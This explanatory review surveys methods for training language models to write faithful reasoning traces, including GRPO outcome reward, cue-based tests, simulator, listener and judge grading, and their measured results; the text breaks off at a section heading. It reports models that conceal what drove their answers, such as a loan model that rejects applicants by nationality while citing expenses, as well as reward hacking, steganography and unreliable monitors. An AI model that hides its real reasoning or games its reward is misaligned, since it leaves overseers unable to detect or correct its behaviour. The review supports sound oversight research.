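# Training faithful reasoning without an outside grader model

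## What is faithfulness training, and where do other models enter it?

Faithfulness training teaches language models to write reasoning that reflects how they reach their answers. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, trying alternatives and checking results. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Developers use it for oversight. People, or more often other models, read traces for signs that a system is cheating on a task or working against its users. This helps only if the trace is related to what produced the answer, and the usual training does not require that.

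The problem has become more pressing in 2026. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially less monitorable, meaning that someone reading its trace is less able to detect what the model is doing. Google DeepMind said its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible. Davies and Bearman (2026) collected these disclosures in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and pointed out that they rest mainly on the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

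Most faithfulness training uses a second model to read and judge the reasoning traces. A smaller body of work tries to compute the training signal from the answers, probabilities or internal activations of the model being trained. Both approaches modify ordinary training.

### Outcome reward and GRPO

Developers train reasoning largely by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored higher. A rollout is one sampled reasoning trace with its answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines it as zero at every step until the response ends, when the policy receives a single score.

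No other model has to compute that score. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used rules to check answers to mathematics problems against known results, and ran generated code against test cases. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call this a verifiable reward, meaning a simple deterministic function, usually with two values, that replaces scoring by a large model.

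DeepSeek-AI paired it with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several rollouts for the same question (16 in DeepSeek-AI's runs) and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In an invented example, the prompt for a multiple-choice question adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. Researchers call such an addition a cue. B is correct, and the policy generates four rollouts.

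| Rollout | What the trace contains | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sound derivation, which produced the answer | B | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | A derivation built around B, which came from the cue; no mention of the professor | B | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | A derivation with an arithmetic slip, which produced the answer | C | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A guess, described as a guess | D | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update makes the traces and answers in rollouts 1 and 2 more likely and those in rollouts 3 and 4 less likely, though GRPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. The trace in rollout 2 misreports where the answer came from, but the rollout gets the same advantage as rollout 1. Rollouts 3 and 4 get negative advantages even though their traces report the source accurately.

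The size of the push depends on how the other rollouts for the same question did. If only rollout 1 had been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so its advantage would have risen to 1.73 and the other three would have received −0.58 each. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division, but hard questions with one or two lucky successes, which may be the most instructive, then count for less.

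Suppose something adds half a point for every faithful trace. The four rewards become 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Rollout 1's advantage rises to 1.51 and rollout 2's falls to 0.30, while the two wrong answers still have negative advantages, at −0.90 each. Faithfulness training of this kind means finding something that can award the half point reliably. The bonus cancels out if every rollout in the group earns it, so whatever awards it must give it to only some of them.

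### What the word covers

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other, and they warned that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

Davies and Bearman describe several ways a trace can be unfaithful, and no single test catches all of them. The model may have already settled on an answer by the time it finished processing the prompt, so that the trace only justifies the answer after the fact. The model may need the extra computation that writing a trace allows, while the words carry little of that computation. Or the wording may encode information in a form that an ordinary reader cannot see, which is called steganography.

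Researchers also cannot yet measure faithfulness directly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation perfectly as a reasoning process, so nobody can compare the trace with it. Every test of faithfulness and every reward for it therefore relies on a proxy, and researchers disagree about which proxies to trust.

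A faithful trace doesn't have to reach the correct answer. In rollout 3, the trace includes the mistake that led to C, so it is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

Legibility is the degree to which a reader other than the model can follow a trace and reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues divide this into two scores, each assigned by a language model on a scale from 0 to 4. Their legibility score, which uses the term more narrowly, measures whether a person can follow the text, and their coverage score measures whether the text contains all the steps that person would need. On difficult tasks that the models had solved, all five models tested averaged above 97 per cent of the maximum for legibility and above 95 per cent for coverage. These scores suggest that the traces were readable, but Emmons and colleagues state explicitly that faithfulness needs a separate test.

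Legibility can also be poor even when performance improves sharply. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward partly measures legibility without a grader, because it only requires counting words, but it slightly reduced performance. It does nothing for faithfulness, because a rationalisation written entirely in the target language receives the full reward.

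In work on answering questions from documents, a sentence is called faithful if the supplied text supports it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the word this way. A separate detection model checks each sentence of the trace against the context, and when it finds an unsupported one, the method cuts the trace there and samples a new continuation. Wang and colleagues' survey separates this sense of faithfulness from the others by classifying disagreement with the input as hallucination. The distinction is sensible because every sentence in a trace may agree with the document while the trace still omits what decided the answer.

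Outcome reward does not ensure that reasoning is faithful even to a supplied document. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step agreement with a context, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on task score alone improved its answers but reduced its agreement with the context. Agreement fell from 67.7 to 63.6 as scored by one judging model and from 68.2 to 64.8 as scored by another.

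### Why outcome reward is not enough

There is a reasonable argument that outcome reward alone should produce faithful traces. If working a problem out in text makes right answers more likely, training reinforces doing so, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to hide its reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models cues and looked for an acknowledgement of them in the reasoning traces. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) summarises that work and a later study as showing that traces become more revealing early in outcome-reward training, but that the improvement often levels off or reverses with further training.

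*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary research write-up, shows in a small experiment that a model can learn a rule completely and still leave it out of its traces. The experimenters gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open chat model, descriptions of loan applicants listing their age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They labelled every Canadian "approve" and every American "reject". They then trained the model with GRPO, giving up to 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to half a point each for proper formatting and a valid answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

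Within about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule. On 2,000 new applicants, its decisions followed nationality about 99.5 per cent of the time. Its traces mentioned nationality in 43.9 per cent of cases, compared with 42.8 per cent before training. These mentions were nearly always in a recap of the application and never given as a reason. The rest of its argument did change. Given two applications identical except for nationality, both with expenses 1,090 dollars above income, the model treated the shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

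The experimenters then checked whether the traces affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 cases in which the trace did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old trace and sampled a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. So the recommendation depended on the trace, but the trace was still unfaithful because it left out the nationality that had shaped it. A reward that only checked for dependence would have given most of these traces a high score.

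A reader of the post objected that this dependence may be shallow. The reader suggested that the model decides on its verdict first, and that the final step reads it back from the trace only because training never made that unreliable. When the experimenters let the model keep reasoning after the switch, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75 per cent, which gives the objection some support.

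The write-up attributes the model's silence about nationality to how GRPO works. Training can only reinforce what the policy already samples, so it can't reinforce citing nationality if no rollout ever does so. Runs with other attributes fit this explanation. Citing an attribute tended to become more common if it had correlated with correct answers before training, and rarer if the correlation had been negative, though the shifts were modest in both directions. The experiment is limited because it used only one model, which earlier tuning may have discouraged from citing protected attributes, and a rule simple enough to apply without any reasoning.

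Reasoning models given hints appear more faithful than this, though they are far from perfect. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the trace acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8 per cent, neither did. That leaves close to 88 per cent in which the trace acknowledged the hint. However, these hints were openly stated in the prompt, and the models had not been trained to rely on them.

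The most favourable evidence for outcome reward comes from Xiong and colleagues. They trained two small models with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding correct answers and, at a tenth of the weight, correct format. At intervals they inserted hints that pointed to wrong answers and had another model, the monitor, read the traces and judge whether the hint had driven the answer. Their score multiplies the monitor's success rate at catching hint-driven answers by its success rate at clearing the rest, so a perfect score is 1.

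| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains are real, but they are averages over two models, and the early column reports the best checkpoint, which overstates performance when scores fluctuate during training. The gains also depend on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions lowered its science score slightly and its code score markedly. Instruction-following data (tasks with checkable constraints on the output) helped most reliably, even when added late. Another 600 steps of training on it raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57. Problem difficulty also mattered, with the smaller model averaging 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard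 ones.

The source of the gains is less encouraging. As scores rose, entropy fell, meaning the model had settled into a narrower set of reasoning patterns. Attention to the prompt increased from both the trace and the answer, while attention from the answer to the trace tended to fall. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, since a model that attends closely to its prompt may mention a hint in the trace without using the trace to produce the answer. They also replaced the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with their main score for Qwen3-4B and less consistently for the smaller model.

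In these results, faithfulness under outcome reward varies unpredictably with the data, model and task. Making it reliable requires rewarding faithfulness itself or training on examples of it, which usually involves other models.

### Five places for another model

Pan and colleagues sort rewards by origin into learned models, rules and the policy itself. For faithfulness training one has to look beyond the reward, because another model can enter the pipeline in five places:

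- **Scoring traces.** A model reads the trace and grades it, as the sentence detector in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* does.
- **Simulating behaviour.** A model called a simulator reads the trace and predicts how its author will answer a changed question. The trace earns credit if the prediction is right.
- **Rewriting traces.** A model edits an unfaithful trace into a better one, which then serves as a training example.
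- **Generating altered inputs or traces.** A model writes the changed questions, cues or damaged traces that a test requires.
- **Evaluating the result.** A model judges the traces after training, or at checkpoints, without any influence on the reward.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a single pipeline that uses a model in nearly all of these places, though not always an outside one. The table compares their method with the two outcome-reward experiments.

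| Place | *Do models say what they learn?* | Xiong and colleagues | Hase and Potts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring traces | Nobody | Nobody | Only through the simulator |
| Simulating behaviour | Nobody | Nobody | An outside model |
| Rewriting traces | Nobody | Nobody | The policy itself |
| Generating altered inputs or traces | A program | Fixed templates; GPT-4o-mini for wrong answers to open mathematics problems; Qwen3-32B for some draft traces | A program for cues; a language model for other changed questions |
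| Evaluating the result | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | An outside simulator |

A method can therefore use another model in one part but not in another, so anyone claiming that it needs no other model has to specify which part they mean. An outside grader is a model that contributes to the reward and is neither the policy nor a copy of it. A self-computed reward comes from the outputs, probabilities or activations of the policy itself or of a copy frozen before training. By these definitions, neither of the two outcome-reward experiments used an outside grader, though each used another model to evaluate the results.

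The effect of another model's errors depends on its role. When a scorer or simulator errs, the policy learns from the error and may learn to exploit it. A rewriter passes on its own phrasing. A generator that writes a narrow range of questions leaves the policy untested outside that range. An evaluator's mistakes mislead the people who decide whether the method worked, but they do not change the policy.

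A policy that writes its own training examples can still depend on an outside model. In the pipeline of Hase and Potts, the policy rewrites its own traces, but the simulator, an outside model, checks each rewrite and so determines which ones become training examples. The policy tries up to ten times to produce a rewrite that passes.

Other models are hardest to remove from evaluation, because the traces need a reader and the choice of reader can change the result. Xiong and colleagues repeated part of their scoring with a second monitor, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two monitors' scores correlated at 0.88 or higher on four of five tasks, but only at 0.62 on the code task.

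## How do outside models grade reasoning, and how well does it work?

If a reasoning trace reports what decided the answer, an outside model that reads it should be able to predict what the policy would do when that factor changes. Some methods grade the trace on whether these predictions are correct. In others, the outside model finishes a half-written trace, looks for an admission that a cue decided the answer, or compares each sentence with a document. All of these methods have produced measurable improvements, though they do not all measure the same thing.

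### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Hase and Potts train models to write traces that make their behaviour predictable. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, starts with pairs of questions. In the main version, each pair is a multiple-choice question with and without a cue inserted by a program. One question was about the Sun's pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. The options were "four times as much" and "twice as much", and the cue was a comment beside the first option that wrongly marked it as correct.

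The policy answers both questions. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, chose "four times as much" when the comment was present and "twice as much" when it was absent. In its trace for the cued question, the model stated that the first option was correct and gave no reason.

The simulator then reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts how the policy will answer the question without the cue. The trace passes if the prediction is correct. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the trace. Comparing the two predictions shows whether the trace helped the simulator, misled it or made no difference. Training gives a weight of 5 to examples where the trace helped or misled.

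If a trace fails, an untrained copy of the policy rewrites it. When the cue has changed the answer, the instructions for rewriting are very direct. The copy begins with the reasoning the policy gave without the cue, declares that it is changing its answer because of the cue, and ends with the changed answer. A rewrite that passes the simulator's check becomes a positive example, and the original trace becomes a negative one. Training then minimises a contrastive loss:

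loss = −R × log p(positive example) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(negative example) + ε)

Here p is the probability that the policy assigns to a trace and its answer, R is the weight, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The loss falls as the positive example becomes more likely and the negative one less likely. Hase and Potts repeat the procedure for up to six rounds with fresh traces. They also train the policy on its own answers to many of the uncued questions to keep those answers stable.

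After training, the model calculated in its trace for the Mars question that the force would double, wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically", and chose it anyway. The method lets the model follow cues as long as the trace reveals that it did.

The weighting can still change how often the model follows cues. A trace usually helps the simulator only when a cue has changed the answer, because the simulator rarely predicts this without the trace. Giving those examples extra weight reinforces both admitting the cue's influence and following the cue. Hase and Potts chose a weighting of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, while higher values could increase it.

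The rewriting template also leaves open whether a trace shows the order in which the model reasoned. On a legal problem about arson, a trained model argued for one option and then said it would defer to a Stanford professor who preferred the other. That statement correctly predicts the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model formed its own view before deferring, because the training traces followed the same order.

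### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

In the main experiment, gpt-oss-120b was the policy and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, was the simulator. Hase and Potts averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. They trained on six cues, including professors' endorsements and fake answer keys, and held out six others for testing, including a user afraid of being fired and an answer from a ouija board. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the training cues changed 35 per cent of the policy's answers and the held-out cues changed 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent from sampling twice.

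The main score, the G-mean, is the square root of the product of two rates: the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator correctly flags and the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. A simulator that flagged every answer would score zero. Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers flagged rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Predictions made without the trace barely improved, so the gain came from the traces.

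These improvements carried over to new subjects, but not to cues that argue against an option. The table gives G-means from two smaller experiments, both of which used MMLU for training.

| Policy | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 51 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | School science questions | 55 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Everyday ethics questions | 36 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exam questions | 25 | 72 |
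| Qwen3-235B | Cues favouring an option | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | Cues against an option | 53 | 57 |

The last row comes from a run trained on four dissuading cues, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. These cues changed 18 per cent of answers, nearly as many as the 22 per cent changed by the persuading cues. The policy also fitted the training examples perfectly, so the rewriting seems to have worked, but what the policy learned did not extend to new questions. Hase and Potts link this failure to language models' known difficulty with negation, but they did not test that explanation.

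Gains were much smaller when a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by changing a request for the most likely option to the least likely one, or by replacing the substance in a chemistry problem. Hase and Potts kept questions on which the policy and simulator disagreed about the right answer, which forced the simulator to rely on the trace. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on SNLI, but this overstates the improvement in the traces, because the advantage from reading the trace instead of only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. On a set of questions about justice, that advantage grew from 1.5 to 3 points. On two other datasets the simulator improved only because the policy's answers had become easier to predict, and on MMLU it didn't improve at all.

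A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the policy had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. The trained policy guessed which cue to discuss and often guessed wrong. A policy can fairly easily explain a professor's opinion that it sees in the question, but it cannot cover every possible change to a question in its trace. Cue training did not transfer to the generic questions either.

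Much of the method's efficiency comes from rewriting. With cues, rewriting reached a G-mean of 78 per cent in two hours, while reinforcement learning against the same simulator took more than ten. On held-out cues, rewriting reached 81 per cent and reinforcement learning about 67 per cent. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, whereas rewriting left it almost unchanged. With generic questions, rewriting succeeded only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so Hase and Potts added 16 sampled traces per question.

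Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped less than training. The best prompt, which described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B in detail, raised the model's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Training usually lowered task accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

It is unclear how good the simulator has to be. Hase and Potts compared two very large models as simulators, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, and both worked. They did not try a small simulator or use the policy as its own simulator. Even when the policy was the small Qwen3-4B, the simulator was DeepSeek-V3. Using the simulator instead of the policy as the rewriter made little difference, so rewriting does not appear to require an outside model.

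### Finishing another model's reasoning

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, test whether other models can continue a trace to the same answer. In their method, REMUL, the policy acts as a speaker and writes a trace and an answer. A program cuts the trace off after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its lines. Three listener models receive the question and each shortened trace, finish the reasoning and answer. The reward is the number of listener answers that match the speaker's:

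reward = matches across 3 listeners × 3 cut-off points

The maximum reward is therefore nine, and GRPO trains the speaker on this reward. The reward doesn't depend on whether the speaker's answer is correct, so a wrong answer still receives nine if all three listeners reach it from every cut-off point.

Sivakumaran and colleagues justify the reward by calling faithfulness a "multi-party property". In their view, a faithful trace lets a similarly capable listener reach the speaker's conclusion without being shown that conclusion. This makes some sense, because a trace that leads competent readers to a different conclusion may be leaving out what decided the answer.

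A trace can lead listeners to the speaker's answer without being faithful. In the loan experiment described earlier, the trained model rejected Americans because of their nationality but wrote about their expenses. A listener who read that the shortfall was a serious risk would probably reject the application too, so the misleading trace would earn a high reward. Listener agreement is closer to a measure of legibility than of faithfulness. Listeners also see the question, so they may agree with the speaker because they solved it the same way. A prediction made without the trace, like the simulator's, would show how often this happens, but REMUL has no equivalent. A related reward for sufficiency also depends on an outside reader, with gpt-4o-mini as the scorer.

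REMUL improved scores on tests that its reward did not directly target. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained the policy on 1,250 reasoning problems and evaluated it on four other benchmarks. The table averages their results for Qwen3-14B. Among answers changed by a hint, "Hint cited" is the share whose trace gives the hint as the reason, detected from a list of words. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its trace to answer correctly. The mistake score is higher when errors inserted into the trace do more damage to the answer.

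| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hint cited (%) | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Full REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The listener reward alone improved all three faithfulness measures but lowered accuracy. When a reward for correct answers was added to the same GRPO run, the two goals interfered. Full REMUL instead follows the listener training with supervised training, with the loss computed only on the final answer tokens. This recovered the accuracy but lost some of the faithfulness gain.

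The last row shows a risk for any method that trains on cues. The policy rewarded for citing hints got by far the highest score on that test, yet its answers depended less on its traces than before training. A model can evidently learn to mention hints without relying more on its written reasoning. Counterfactual Simulation Training discourages indiscriminate mentions by penalising false admissions, but it does not test whether the answer depends on the trace.

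Sivakumaran and colleagues also checked whether the listeners had to be different models. The usual pool was Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B, the last of which shared the Qwen speaker's starting point. Replacing the pool with three instances of the speaker's own model preserved the accuracy gain but left only about a quarter of the improvement in hint citation on two benchmarks. On one of these, the citation rate rose from 56.7 to 57.3 per cent, compared with 59.3 for the mixed pool. That benchmark has only 120 questions, but the other has 3,259 and gave a similar result. A single listener drawn at random worked worse overall, so both the variety and the number of listeners seem to matter.

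A grading model rated the trained traces somewhat more readable, and they contained fewer expressions such as "wait" or "hold on". Sivakumaran and colleagues regard this more direct style as an improvement. It is easier to follow, but a trace that omits a wrong turn the model took would be less faithful, and counting these expressions cannot show whether the model took fewer wrong turns or left them out of the trace.

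### Teaching admissions before reinforcement learning

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use outside models before reinforcement learning begins. They address reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. They accept that some flaws will go unnoticed and try to make the policy disclose when it exploits them.

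Verbalization fine-tuning first collects answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without a cue pointing to a wrong option. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet identifies cases in which the cue changed the answer but the reasoning trace left out the cue's influence. Claude 4 Sonnet then makes small edits to the trace from the uncued question so that it mentions the cue and ends with the cued answer. If the cue had no effect, the example keeps the uncued reasoning. The method then trains Llama on these examples with ordinary supervised learning.

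The reinforcement learning that follows deliberately rewards cheating. On 90 per cent of the questions, a cue points to a wrong answer and only that answer earns a point. On the remainder there is no cue and the correct answer earns the point. A simple rule calculates the reward without reading the trace. Turpin and colleagues measure how much cheating escapes notice:

undetected cue use = (1 − share admitted) × share of answers influenced by the cue

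Fine-tuning used two cues, and the results below are averages over five others. The comparison method, consistency training, is meant to make the policy ignore cues altogether.

| Preparation | Admitted before RL | Admitted after RL | Undetected cue use after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three policies learned to follow the cues almost every time during reinforcement learning. Beforehand, consistency training had looked better than verbalization fine-tuning, with undetected cue use at 2.5 per cent compared with 6 per cent, because it made the policy less responsive to cues. That benefit disappeared once reinforcement learning rewarded following the cues.

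Admissions rose from 43 to 94 per cent even though the reward gave no credit for them. Turpin and colleagues think a policy that already discusses cues can more easily exploit them by reasoning openly. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the policy already samples, which fits their explanation. Fine-tuning had led the policy to sample admissions, and if those traces led to the rewarded answer more reliably, GRPO would have made them more common.

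The admissions became less informative, however. Before reinforcement learning, most traces mentioned both the cued answer and the one the evidence supported. Afterwards, they mostly noted a hint and followed it. The policy also came to admit influence almost every time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influenced and uninfluenced answers, started at 68 per cent, peaked at 77 and fell to 57 late in training. Always admitting influence works in an environment where cues almost always determine the answer, but it would cause false alarms elsewhere.

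Turpin and colleagues also left three cues out of reinforcement learning. The policy still became more responsive to them, but its output mentioned their influence 74 per cent of the time. This left undetected cue use at 15 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without the fine-tuning. But all the cues were fairly similar, and the judge was told which one to look for. An unusual exploit might be much harder for the model to describe.

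Hase and Potts compared the two methods on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. Their own training raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Their test is stricter in one respect, because the simulator must predict the answer the model would give without the cue, whereas a judge can accept an admission that leaves that answer unclear. But the comparison covers only fine-tuning, and verbalization fine-tuning made its largest difference only after reinforcement learning.

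### Checking steps against a document

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* and *GRACE* grade individual reasoning steps against a supplied text. *GRACE* calls agreement with that text context faithfulness, and distinguishes it from process faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's own decision process. A trace that accurately records how the model misread a document has only process faithfulness.

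In FaithRL, the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, the sentence detector is a small model called HHEM-2.1. When the final answer is correct, each supported sentence earns 1 point and each unsupported sentence loses 1. When the answer is wrong, the whole trace gets −1. The policy could exploit this by writing true but useless sentences, so a second model measures how similar each sentence is to earlier ones, and the reward falls when the trace keeps repeating itself.

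For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of answers supported by the documents rose from 66 to 80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent under ordinary GRPO. On news questions that the model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in the trace fell from 21 to 7.5 per cent. The results depended on the grader. For Qwen3-1.7B, support rose from 90.1 to 91.5 per cent with HHEM-2.1 as the grader, but fell to 83.4 per cent with Qwen3-8B.

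*GRACE* supplies labels for building and testing such graders. Three open models labelled the steps in traces from ten models, and the training set contains 6,915 traces on which the three largely agreed. People labelled another 437 traces, chosen because the three models had disagreed about them. In this difficult set, almost half of the traces with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, so an outcome reward would have reinforced them. Adding step-level signals to reinforcement learning improved accuracy and agreement with the context.

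### Where each method depends on outside models

The methods use outside models in different places. Verbalization fine-tuning has no outside grader during reinforcement learning, but it depends on examples that Claude selects and writes. REMUL's listeners fit the simulator role only loosely, because they complete the original problem rather than predicting an answer to a changed one.

| Method | Scoring traces | Simulating behaviour | Rewriting traces | Generating altered inputs or traces | Evaluating the result |
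|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | Only through the simulator | Outside model | Untrained copy of the policy | Program for cues; language model for generic questions | Outside simulator |
| REMUL | Only through the listeners | Three listeners, one from the speaker's own base model | Nobody | Program that shortens traces | Word list for hints; outside model for legibility |
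| Verbalization fine-tuning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before RL | Nobody | Claude 4 Sonnet | Program for cues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FaithRL | HHEM-2.1 and a similarity model | Nobody | Policy, by resampling from the cut | Program that cuts traces | Qwen3-32B |
| *GRACE* | Three models label the training set | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | People label the test set |

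## Why try to train without an outside grader?

There are several reasons to keep outside models out of the reward. Some are supported by measurements and others only by argument, and a few apply only to particular kinds of grader.

### Graders see only text

Suppose one model solves a problem step by step and writes the steps down. Another settles on the answer first and then writes the same steps to justify it. A grader that reads only the text must give both traces the same score. Pan and colleagues make this argument and conclude that better reward design cannot correct the problem while the grader sees only text, though it could in principle correct a grader's preference for long answers.

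Training against an outside grader can make explanations less faithful. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira et al., 2025) found this with preference optimisation, which trains a policy towards outputs that a reward model scores highly. The policy can write whatever explanation scores well, regardless of how it reached the answer. When the reward model also received an estimate of what had caused the answer, the policy wrote fewer misleading explanations. The paper showed this only in controlled settings.

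The objection is weaker when the grading uses evidence from outside the trace. Counterfactual Simulation Training, for example, uses the policy's answers to changed questions. The objection applies fully to a policy that reads and grades its own traces, so removing the outside model helps only if the new signal draws on the policy's behaviour or internal computation.

### Graders make mistakes

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests how well language models judge the steps of a trace. In this benchmark, a trace is faithful if every step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. This should be easier to judge than whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, because the judge needs only the text.

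Mittal and Arike started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution to sound plausible but no longer follow from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In one test, three judges saw a single step with the steps before it and decided whether it followed. In another, they saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

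| Judge | Single step: faults caught (%) | Single step: false alarms (%) | Whole solution: fault noticed (%) | Whole solution: exact step found (%) | Whole solution: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The judges did fairly well on single steps. With whole solutions, they noticed most of the faults but also objected to between 40 and 55 per cent of the sound solutions, so a reward based on these judgements would penalise about half of the sound solutions. A reward for individual steps would often penalise the wrong step, although when the judges reported a fault, they placed it within two steps of the real one 76 to 81 per cent of the time.

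The judges also scored incomplete solutions too generously. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 per cent of the middle steps and had the judges rate completeness on the 0 to 4 coverage scale introduced by Emmons and colleagues. GPT-4.1, which was shown the original solution and the deleted steps, supplied reference scores. With 70 per cent of the middle steps missing, the reference score averaged 2.17, while the judges' scores averaged 2.9 to 3.3. With only 10 per cent missing, the judges gave 94 to 98 per cent of the maximum score. The similarly high coverage scores that Emmons and colleagues reported therefore do not rule out missing steps.

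The benchmark covers only mathematics, uses one prompt per test, and takes its reference scores for completeness from a language model. The judges are 2025 models, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

A judge's explanation is not a reliable check on its verdict either. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models to compare pairs of summaries and explain their choices. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they differed little. Labels identified one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older method. When the judges saw false labels and then the true ones, between 76 and 85 per cent of their verdicts changed. In a related test, the explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same.

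Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness and other criteria before scoring made almost no difference. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judges had to write down quoted evidence for each criterion, could not revise it, and then scored the summaries from that evidence alone. With this procedure, only 5 to 22 per cent of verdicts changed.

These judges were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tapwal and colleagues tested summaries rather than reasoning traces and give no confidence intervals. The result is still relevant because a grader in a cue experiment may see the same cue as the policy, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. The grader could then be swayed by the cue it is supposed to detect, though this study does not test that.

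### When the judge becomes the reward

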